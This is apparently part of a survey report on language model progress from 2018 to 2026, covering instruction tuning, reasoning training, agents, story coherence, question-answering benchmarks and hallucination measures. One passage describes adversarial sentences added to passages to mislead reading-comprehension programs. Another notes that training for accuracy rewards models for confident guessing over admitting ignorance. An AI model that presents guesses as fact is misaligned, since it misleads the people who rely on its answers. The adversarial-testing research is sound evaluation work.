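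One way to tell the two kinds of gain apart is to keep the old model, improve the prompt and see how much of the gap closes. Ouyang and colleagues' competition provides a rough version of this test. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the winning prompt. An even match would be 50%, so one researcher's hour of work closed about two-fifths of the gap. The rest may not be a difference in ability, because GPT-3 was given the same opening for every kind of request, and a prompt written for each task might have done better. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though such requests were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could already do these things with more careful prompting.

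ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the most important case. OpenAI trained it by the InstructGPT method, but also had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant; this was the main addition. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early that year. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ much from those of earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said that software developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Both were judging their own company's product, but they had little reason to understate how new it was.

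ChatGPT drew a much larger public response than the technical change behind it would suggest. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users within two months. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports more than 30 million over the same period, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers. Even by the lower figure, tens of millions of people used a language model for the first time, for free and without needing to write a clever prompt.

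ChatGPT's launch was therefore mostly a gain in access. Liam Fedus, who worked on it, told Heaven that the conversational training had a large positive effect, so the gain did not come only from the new web page. Most people encountered several years of progress all at once in November 2022, so anyone who judges the pace of progress by public attention will see a leap then. Gains in access also have a limit that gains in ability may not have, because better instruction training can't improve access further once a model does its best on the first plain request.

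A user now only had to supply the film review and a question in ordinary words. Later changes in method helped little with such a simple task.

### Written reasoning and checkable problems

A reward model can predict which answer people would like, but not which is correct. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI said the chatbot made confident mistakes partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth. For some problems, a program can provide one by comparing the answer to a sum with the known result or by testing code.

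OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely available model whose main strength came from training on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI did not publish the details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning before its answer. A program then scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so a right attempt scores 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If attempts that double-check a step are right more often, double-checking becomes more common.

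Writing out the reasoning helps because the network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that writes 2,000 tokens before answering can therefore do far more calculation than one that answers at once, and it can look back at its intermediate results. This takes more time and computing power, which a film review seldom justifies. A reasoning model might note that the complaint concerns only the plot and that the words after "but" give the verdict, and then reach the same answer as ChatGPT. OpenAI later automated the choice of how long to reason. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), GPT-5 responds quickly to some requests and reasons at length about others.

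It is harder to tell with this training than with ChatGPT's whether the model gains new abilities or better access to ones it already had. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them, so training has to start from solutions the model already finds occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. Training it to succeed on the first try could count as better access to an existing ability. But each round of training changes what the model attempts in the next, and after many rounds it may reach solutions that the original would practically never have written. Succeeding on the first try is also more useful than succeeding once in 100 tries, because someone who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which try is right.

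### Agents

An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a web search or a few lines of code. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes either another command or a final report, which ends the loop. The user no longer has to supply the text to work on. If a user asks what share of critics liked a film, an agent can find reviews, judge each one, run a short program to count the verdicts and return a percentage.

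Small error rates compound over long tasks. If all 100 steps of a task must succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its tasks, and one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. Real agents can do better if they notice and fix their mistakes, which is one reason the habits learned on checkable problems are useful here. Agents also have to look for alternatives when the obvious approach fails. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、最上位モデル「Claude Opus 4.5」発表* (2025), a Japanese report on a model from Anthropic, describes a customer-service test in which a customer asked to change an economy ticket that did not allow changes. Earlier models refused. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the seat first, which the rules permitted, and then changing the flight.

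By late 2026, agents worked for days and in large groups. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. The model can pass simpler parts of a job to smaller models. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes it coordinating more than a thousand subagents, each working on part of the job. In one demonstration, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, over 1,000 agents spent eight days building a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer.

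InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) explains that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate programs through their graphical interfaces, so it can work with software that has no special connection for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to research and investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the newer methods have not replaced the older ones.

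Access to new abilities now depends partly on the developer's permission. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations in April 2026 because it judged the model too disruptive for existing safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June with safeguards that block some uses in hacking and biology. The ability had existed for at least two months before the public could use even part of it, so a record of public releases dates some abilities too late.

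### Landmark models, 2018 to 2026

The table gives release or announcement dates. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the date for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from a Romanian news report, *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). The description of GPT-6.2 Astra follows OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Gemini 4 Carbon is listed under the month when Anthropic compared it with Fable 5.2, so it may be slightly older than the table shows.

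| Date | Model | Developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | ELMo | Allen Institute and University of Washington | Contextual embeddings for separate task programs |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Fine-tuning of a whole transformer for each task |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | Fine-tuning after pretraining on both sides of a blank |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Many tasks by prompting, without examples |
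| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Better results from a few examples in the prompt |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | Plain instructions, after training on human preferences |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Conversation, free to the public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | A more capable base model that could also read images |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview) | OpenAI | Long written reasoning, trained on checkable problems |
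| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | A similar method, published along with the model's weights |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Automatic choice between quick replies and long reasoning |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Google's leading model at the end of 2025 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Stronger coding agent, with adjustable reasoning effort |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Restricted release because of its abilities |
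| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Public model of the Mythos class, for tasks lasting days |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Multistep work in ordinary software |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Coordination of more than a thousand subagents |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Better professional work with fewer tokens, at a lower price |

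## Writing coherent text

A text is coherent when each sentence connects to what came before without contradicting it. Fluency only requires that each sentence be grammatical and sound natural. "The bakery closed in March. It therefore has no moons." is fluent but not coherent. A coherent text can be fictional or inaccurate, such as a story about a talking horse or an essay that rests on a false date. However, an account that contradicts itself cannot be wholly true. For stories, *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021), a paper on measuring coherence, adds that a reader must be able to tell how events cause one another or serve the characters' goals.

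Coherence gets harder with length because each new sentence has to fit everything before it. The words in a single sentence only have to make sense together. A paragraph or page also has to stay on its subject and keep its people and objects consistent. A long document has to sustain a plot or an argument over thousands of words. Language models became able to write coherently at these three lengths years apart.

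### Sensible sentences before 2018

By early 2018 an LSTM could write a grammatical sentence, but the sentence often made no sense, as the machine-written endings in SWAG showed. LSTMs were even worse at making one sentence fit with the next. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) quotes a conversation program that Vinyals and Le built in 2015. The program said it was a lawyer when a person asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when the person asked what it did. Each answer fits its question, but the two answers contradict each other. ELMo could not learn to connect sentences better because it was trained on them in shuffled order.

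### Predicting a word from a whole passage

Paperno and colleagues designed LAMBADA to test whether a model uses context from before the last sentence. The model reads a passage of about 75 words from an unpublished novel and predicts its last word. In one passage, a woman tells a man that he only has to click the shutter. He then throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera", a word the model could not reliably predict from that sentence alone.

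To find such passages, the researchers asked one person, then a second, to guess the last word after reading the rest of the passage. If both succeeded, they showed other people only the last sentence, without its final word, and kept the passage if none of ten guesses was right. They kept about one passage in 25, for a total of 10,022.

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every model in the LAMBADA paper | 1% or less |
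| 2018 | Best earlier model with a free choice of words | 19% |
| 2018 | Best earlier model limited to words in the passage | 59% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 53% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, barred from answering with very common words | 63% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with worked examples in the prompt | 86% |
| | People, by OpenAI's estimate | over 95% |

The scores of 1% or less make the 2016 models look worse than they were. Before showing any passages to people, Paperno and colleagues had removed every passage where at least one of four simple language models assigned the correct last word even a small probability.

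GPT-2's gain is also smaller than it looks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares its 53% with the earlier 19%, but a specialised system had already reached 59% by choosing only among words in the passage, which contains the answer more than 80% of the time. GPT-2 was not restricted in this way. Most of its mistakes were sensible continuations that could not end a sentence, which is why barring common words helped. The smallest version of GPT-2, no larger than GPT-1, scored 46% with common words barred, so size was not the main cause of the gain.

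### GPT-2's unicorns

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict one word, but to write a page, a model must get hundreds right in a row. In GPT-2's best-known sample, Radford and colleagues supplied two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued with a nine-paragraph news article. In it, a fictional biologist named Jorge Pérez goes up the valley, comments on the animals' dialect and finally says that only DNA can settle where they came from. No earlier sample in this report stays on one subject for nearly as long.

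The researchers picked this article from ten attempts, but it still contradicts itself. In one sentence the unicorns are named after their "distinctive horn", and in the next they have four horns each.

The unselected samples in the same paper are a fairer guide. One continues a history of an American army company with the life of a Captain James Dall. It sounds just like a regimental history, but the career it describes is impossible. Dall is born in 1829, "during the Revolution", and joins the army in 1836, at the age of seven. He commands a company in the Civil War and is later promoted to second lieutenant, two ranks below captain.

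OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), claims that the model could write coherently for a page or more, but says that a good sample took a few tries. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The announcement also lists faults, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) found that the smallest GPT-2 used context better than an earlier story-writing model, but was just as repetitive when it always chose highly probable words.

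### Can readers tell?

GPT-3 wrote coherent short passages much more reliably than earlier models. In an experiment from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's researchers showed models of several sizes three news articles as examples, then had them write articles of about 200 words from the title and subtitle of another. People judged whether a human or a machine had written each article. They were right about the smallest model's articles 76% of the time. According to *Exploring Transformers in Natural Language Generation* (2021), they were right about GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

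A separate experiment gave similar results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), people correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) reports that training the judges raised their accuracy on GPT-3 only to about 55%.

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, applies the same idea to conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges and the people they messaged were 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games.

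| Machine | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), told to play a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), no persona | 21% |

Judges in a Turing test picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than the real people it played against, but this is poor evidence that it writes coherently. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Adding it to the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model's weights, so the difference came from imitation. ELIZA, which follows simple rules, did as well as GPT-4o, partly because some judges thought an AI would never be so rude.

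Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone cannot win, because every game compares the machine with a real person. This is partly right, since a machine that claimed to be a lawyer in one message and a doctor in the next would probably lose. But the median game lasted only eight short messages, which left little to contradict. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not of intelligence.

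The news experiment is slightly better evidence about coherence, because a model has more chances to go wrong in 200 words of continuous prose. GPT-3 rarely made mistakes that ordinary readers noticed, but it may have made others that they missed.

### Stories of 9,000 words, and novels

Researchers have begun to check long documents for contradictions directly. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, search each story for contradictions and quote both conflicting passages.

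| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions found per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o always wrote fewer than 3,000 words, whatever the prompt asked for. GPT-5, released nine months later, wrote seven times as much without making more contradictions per story. Across all models, the most common errors concerned the order of events and factual details, such as a character's appearance or a number. Typically, a model established a fact in the first third of a story and contradicted it near the middle.

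Novels are about ten times longer. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had two models write stories of up to 100,000 words. An outside program had each model outline the story, then write it one chapter at a time. Wan and Chen compared two ways of carrying information forward. In one, the model rewrote a summary after every chapter. In the other, it kept an itemised record of each character's situation, important past events and unresolved plot points, such as a planted clue, and could search and correct earlier chapters.

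With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, both methods produced just under 7 contradictions per 10,000 words in the shortest stories. At 100,000 words, the rate rose to 9.4 with summaries but only to 7.2 with the record. Wan and Chen counted only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words, because a judge that reads a whole novel misses too many. The results suggest that the rate need not climb much with length if the model has an external record of the story. *ConWriter* (2026) also reports that some models had a lower rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000. At a rate of 7.2, a 100,000-word novel would still contain about 70 contradictions.

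These rates are far higher than the ones Li and colleagues found, but they do not show that models got worse. Both teams tested DOME, an existing story-writing system. Li and colleagues found 1.0 errors per 10,000 words in its stories, while Wan and Chen, using the same formula, found 6.9 with one underlying model and 9.6 with another. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the judges.

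Models also write stories that are too similar. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story." About half featured a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as frequent there as in published novels. More detailed prompts may not fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models prompts from an online writing forum, and the models' stories still resembled one another more than people's did. Telling the models what to avoid or making their word choice more random made little difference. Such repetition is a weakness in an author, but because it occurs across stories rather than within one, as GPT-2's did, each story may still be coherent.

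### An essay that contradicts itself

A document's coherence depends on how its claims relate to one another. For example, an essay might argue that a town should close its library because hardly anyone uses it, then add four pages later that closure would end the overcrowding in the reading room. These reasons contradict each other, so the essay is incoherent even if every sentence is fluent and every paragraph makes sense. A reader may still finish it satisfied, without noticing the contradiction.

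Readers often miss contradictions in stories. To check their automatic judge, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories and hired two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists first studied a list of error types, yet found only 17.1% of the contradictions. They earned a dollar a story and finished in two days, so more careful readers would surely have found more. The automatic judge found 55%, which suggests that the study's contradiction rates are too low by nearly half.

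Counting contradictions is also flawed because it gives every slip the same weight. A novel can still work with 70 small slips, such as a coat that changes colour, while the library essay fails because of one. Li and colleagues' method also cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as a narrator's lies.

### The years between levels

The dates below mark when a model could first produce such a text at least some of the time.

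| What held together | Approximate length | Date | Years since the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence | 25 words or fewer | By 2015 | |
| A page | 300 words | February 2019 (GPT-2) | About 4 |
| A long story | 9,000 words | August 2025 (GPT-5) | About 6½ |
| A novel, with an outside record | 100,000 words | By September 2026 | About 1 |

Models could not dependably write a page until GPT-3 in May 2020. Counting from then would shorten the wait for long stories to about five years. The 2025 date for long stories is the least certain because it rests on the more lenient of the two judges. By Wan and Chen's stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Luna still made about eight contradictions in a story of nearly 10,000 words written in one go. Length grew about thirtyfold between the page and the long story, but only about twelvefold in the step before, so the longer wait does not by itself mean that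 progress slowed.

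## Answering questions

Answering questions is a different skill from writing coherently, and it combines four abilities. Suppose a nurse asks for the highest safe daily dose of a drug. If the prompt includes the drug's leaflet, the model only has to find the number. Without the leaflet, it has to recall the number from its training. If the patient has damaged kidneys and takes two other drugs, the model has to work out an answer that would take a pharmacist some time. If the drug is newer than the model's training text, the model should say it doesn't know. Models gained these abilities years apart, and many leading models are still poor at saying when they don't know.

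### Finding an answer in a passage

SQuAD, the reading test built from Wikipedia articles, measures only the ability to find an answer in a passage. In one example from Rajpurkar and colleagues, the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity", so a program has to recognise that "under" introduces a cause. Few questions require much more than this. In a sample of 192 that the researchers checked by hand, about 14% required combining information from several sentences.

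On SQuAD, a program that used ELMo's vectors scored 85.8 F1, against a human baseline of 91.2. Eleven such programs combined scored 87.4 F1, the best result on the public leaderboard in November 2017, according to Peters and colleagues. Programs passed the human score for exact match, 82.3%, in January 2018, a month before the ELMo paper came out. They passed the human F1 baseline that September, and BERT reached 93.2 F1 in October.

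The January result led to news reports that computers now read better than people. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the claim, partly because the human baseline was weak. For example, when workers were asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". This disagreement over a vague question lowered the human score.

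Some programs also scored high despite understanding little. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Their software changed the names, numbers and other key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

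Researchers gave a good question-answering program a passage and asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The program found the correct answer, John Elway, in the passage. The researchers then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The program changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence was about a different game and gave a jersey number rather than an age.

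| F1 score | Original passage | One random added sentence | Most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 programs | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column is the best known, but it is unfair to people because anyone can slip occasionally, and they had up to five chances to do so on each question. With a single random sentence, people lost about 3 points and the programs lost 29. The programs had mostly learned to look for words that resembled the question. All sixteen programs were older than ELMo, so these results do not show how much ELMo's or BERT's scores would have dropped.

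In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) built the same kind of trap into SQuAD 2.0 by adding over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. A strong program that scored 86 on the old version scored 66 on the new one. Four months later, BERT scored 83.1, against 89.5 for people. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a program first passed the human score in March 2019. Finding answers was therefore the first of the four abilities to match its human baseline, and programs were already close when ELMo appeared.

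### Recalling facts

In a closed-book test, a model gets the question and no passage to search. Two collections became standard for this. TriviaQA contains questions by quiz enthusiasts, and Natural Questions contains real queries that people typed into Google. OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 give these scores:

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 (2019) | 1% or less | not reported |
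| GPT-2 (2019) | 4.1% | not reported |
| GPT-3, given only the question (2020) | 14.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt (2020) | 29.9% | 71.2% |
| A fine-tuned system that searched Wikipedia (2020) | 44.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-2 also had examples in its prompt, so the fair comparison on Natural Questions is between its 4.1% and GPT-3's 29.9%, a sevenfold gain in 15 months. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters in which to store facts. It recalled enough trivia to beat a system that could look things up, so recall of common trivia dates from May 2020. But it did much worse on Natural Questions, which tend to be about finer details.

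Models took longer to get obscure facts right. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released days later, answered about 54% correctly, a figure implied by its other published scores. In fall 2026 the most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The real gain was probably larger than 14 points, because the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

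### Questions that take experts time

Scores on MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam show how models have improved at answering expert-level questions, although recall also raises scores on all three. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in September 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. By mid-2024, a little under four years after MMLU's release, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 88% and 89%, so the test no longer distinguished between them.

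A specialist can answer many MMLU questions immediately. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is harder. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not reveal the answer. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with full use of the web and more than half an hour spent per question. GPT-4 scored about 39%.

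Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length, scored 77% on it, compared with 51% for GPT-4o and about 70% for experts recruited by OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.9% in November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.3% the following February. With so few questions, scores in this range have a standard error of nearly two points, so about two years after its release the benchmark could no longer reliably rank such models.

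The 2025 paper *Humanity's Last Exam* cites scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for building a harder test. Nearly 1,000 researchers contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026). Some questions require translating ancient Palmyrene inscriptions, and others concern tiny anatomical structures in birds. The organisers tested each question on leading models and dropped it if a model answered correctly.

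The first scores, 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, look worse than they should because the organisers had removed the questions that such models could answer. The later rise is still large. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for a version of Gemini 3 in February 2026. The best score on Scale AI's list of 1 May 2026, reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 46.4%.

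| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Score in 2026 | Years from release to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | over 90% | Just under 4 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | 94.3% on Diamond (February) | About 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% (o1) | 48.4% (February) | Not saturated by May 2026, after 1.3 years |

MMLU and GPQA are worth comparing because models started at similar levels on both, 19 and 14 percentage points above guessing. GPQA was much harder for people, yet it remained a useful test of models for about half as long.

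Much stronger models have come out since May 2026, so the best can probably now score well above 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. No model should be able to reach 100%, though, because some of the reference answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible, so a perfect physicist would score about 84% on those 99. The error rate may be lower in other subjects, and Artificial Analysis now also uses a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

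### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that answer such questions still make mistakes that a child would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

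The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model received two scores: the percentage of correct answers on single tries, and a stricter score that credits a family only if the model is consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

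Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, and an ordinary benchmark score does not measure it. The best five models got every family right at least once in four tries, so they had the ability but were inconsistent.

Each original question was included only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly in May or June 2026. This favors questions that models find hard, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. Reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on these questions in the six months before publication.

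### Knowing when not to answer

A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens when a model lacks the answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and declined answers combined, so it leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%. The rate is easy to misread because a model that gets 90 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a higher rate, 8/10 or 80%, although it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers.

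The firm therefore also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If $A$ is the percentage right, $H$ the hallucination rate as a fraction and $N$ the net score, then $N = A - H(100 - A)$. The last two columns below come from this formula. The 2025 row uses figures from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right | Wrong |
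|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% | 13 | 54% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% | 48 | 65% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% | 54 | 59% | 5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Among leading models in fall 2026, the rate of wrong answers varied even more, from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. But Argon's net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it could have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered about half of them.

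OpenAI's own hallucination figures are much lower. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that OpenAI had first listed a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI also changed the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. A hallucination rate is of little use without the questions and formula used to produce it.

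Calibration is another measure of this ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, models state how confident they are in each answer, and the calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. Most early models had errors above 70 points. By May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 51 and GPT-5.4 Pro's was 38. The drop is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the error can shrink through higher accuracy alone. A model that was right 46% of the time and claimed 97% confidence in every answer would also have an error of 51.

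### The fastest and slowest gains

Models improved fastest at answering expert-level questions that require reasoning. On GPQA, they went from 39% to above the experts' score in ten months. No language model could have attempted such questions in early 2018. Recall also improved quickly, and did so fastest between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Finding answers in a passage had the least room to improve after ELMo.

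Language models improved least at knowing when not to answer. In 2018, BERT came within about six points of people on SQuAD 2.0, but that test supplied a passage, so a model could check whether it contained the answer. A model that answers from memory has no passage to check. Even so, GPT-2's probabilities already helped identify its correct answers in 2019. On Natural Questions, it was right on 63% of the 1% of answers it rated most probable, compared with 4.1% overall.

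The slow progress may therefore have more to do with incentives than with any technical limit. On MMLU, guessing blindly earns a quarter of a point on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a developer who trains for high accuracy rewards guessing. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% to 11% or less in about a year, which suggests that a developer who tries can make rapid progress. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis changed its questions in between.

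### Whether the questions leaked

Contamination could explain some of these gains. The best check is to compare scores on public questions with scores on similar private ones. A model that had memorised the public questions would do better on them. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models in October 2026, when some of its questions had been public for almost a year. The average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991. Contamination therefore cannot explain the gains on that test.

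OpenAI tried another method on GPT-3, removing every test question that shared a long run of words with the training text and scoring the model on the rest. The score barely changed on most benchmarks. This method misses questions that were paraphrased in the training text.

MMLU and GPQA have no private versions with similar questions, and test questions that leaked into training data may well have added some points to recent scores on both. But leaks are unlikely to explain the largest jump on GPQA, where o1 scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI says the training data for both models ends in October 2023, a month before GPQA came out. Later fine-tuning could have included newer text, but that applies to both models.

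## Writing software

A programming task can be as small as writing one short function from a description, or it can involve finding and fixing a reported bug in a program with thousands of files. It can also require a change that the program's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, would accept. A change can fix a bug and still be unacceptable, for instance because it duplicates existing code.

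Language models reached roughly 50% on a standard test of writing short functions in 2022, on a test of fixing real bugs in early 2025, and on a test of meeting maintainers' standards in November 2026.

### Short functions

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python programming problems. The model receives a function's name, its inputs and an English description, and writes the rest. A program then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests and counts it as correct only if it passes them all. This is fairer than comparing it with a reference answer, because many different programs can do the same thing. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, a website where programmers share code, already held solutions to many published ones.

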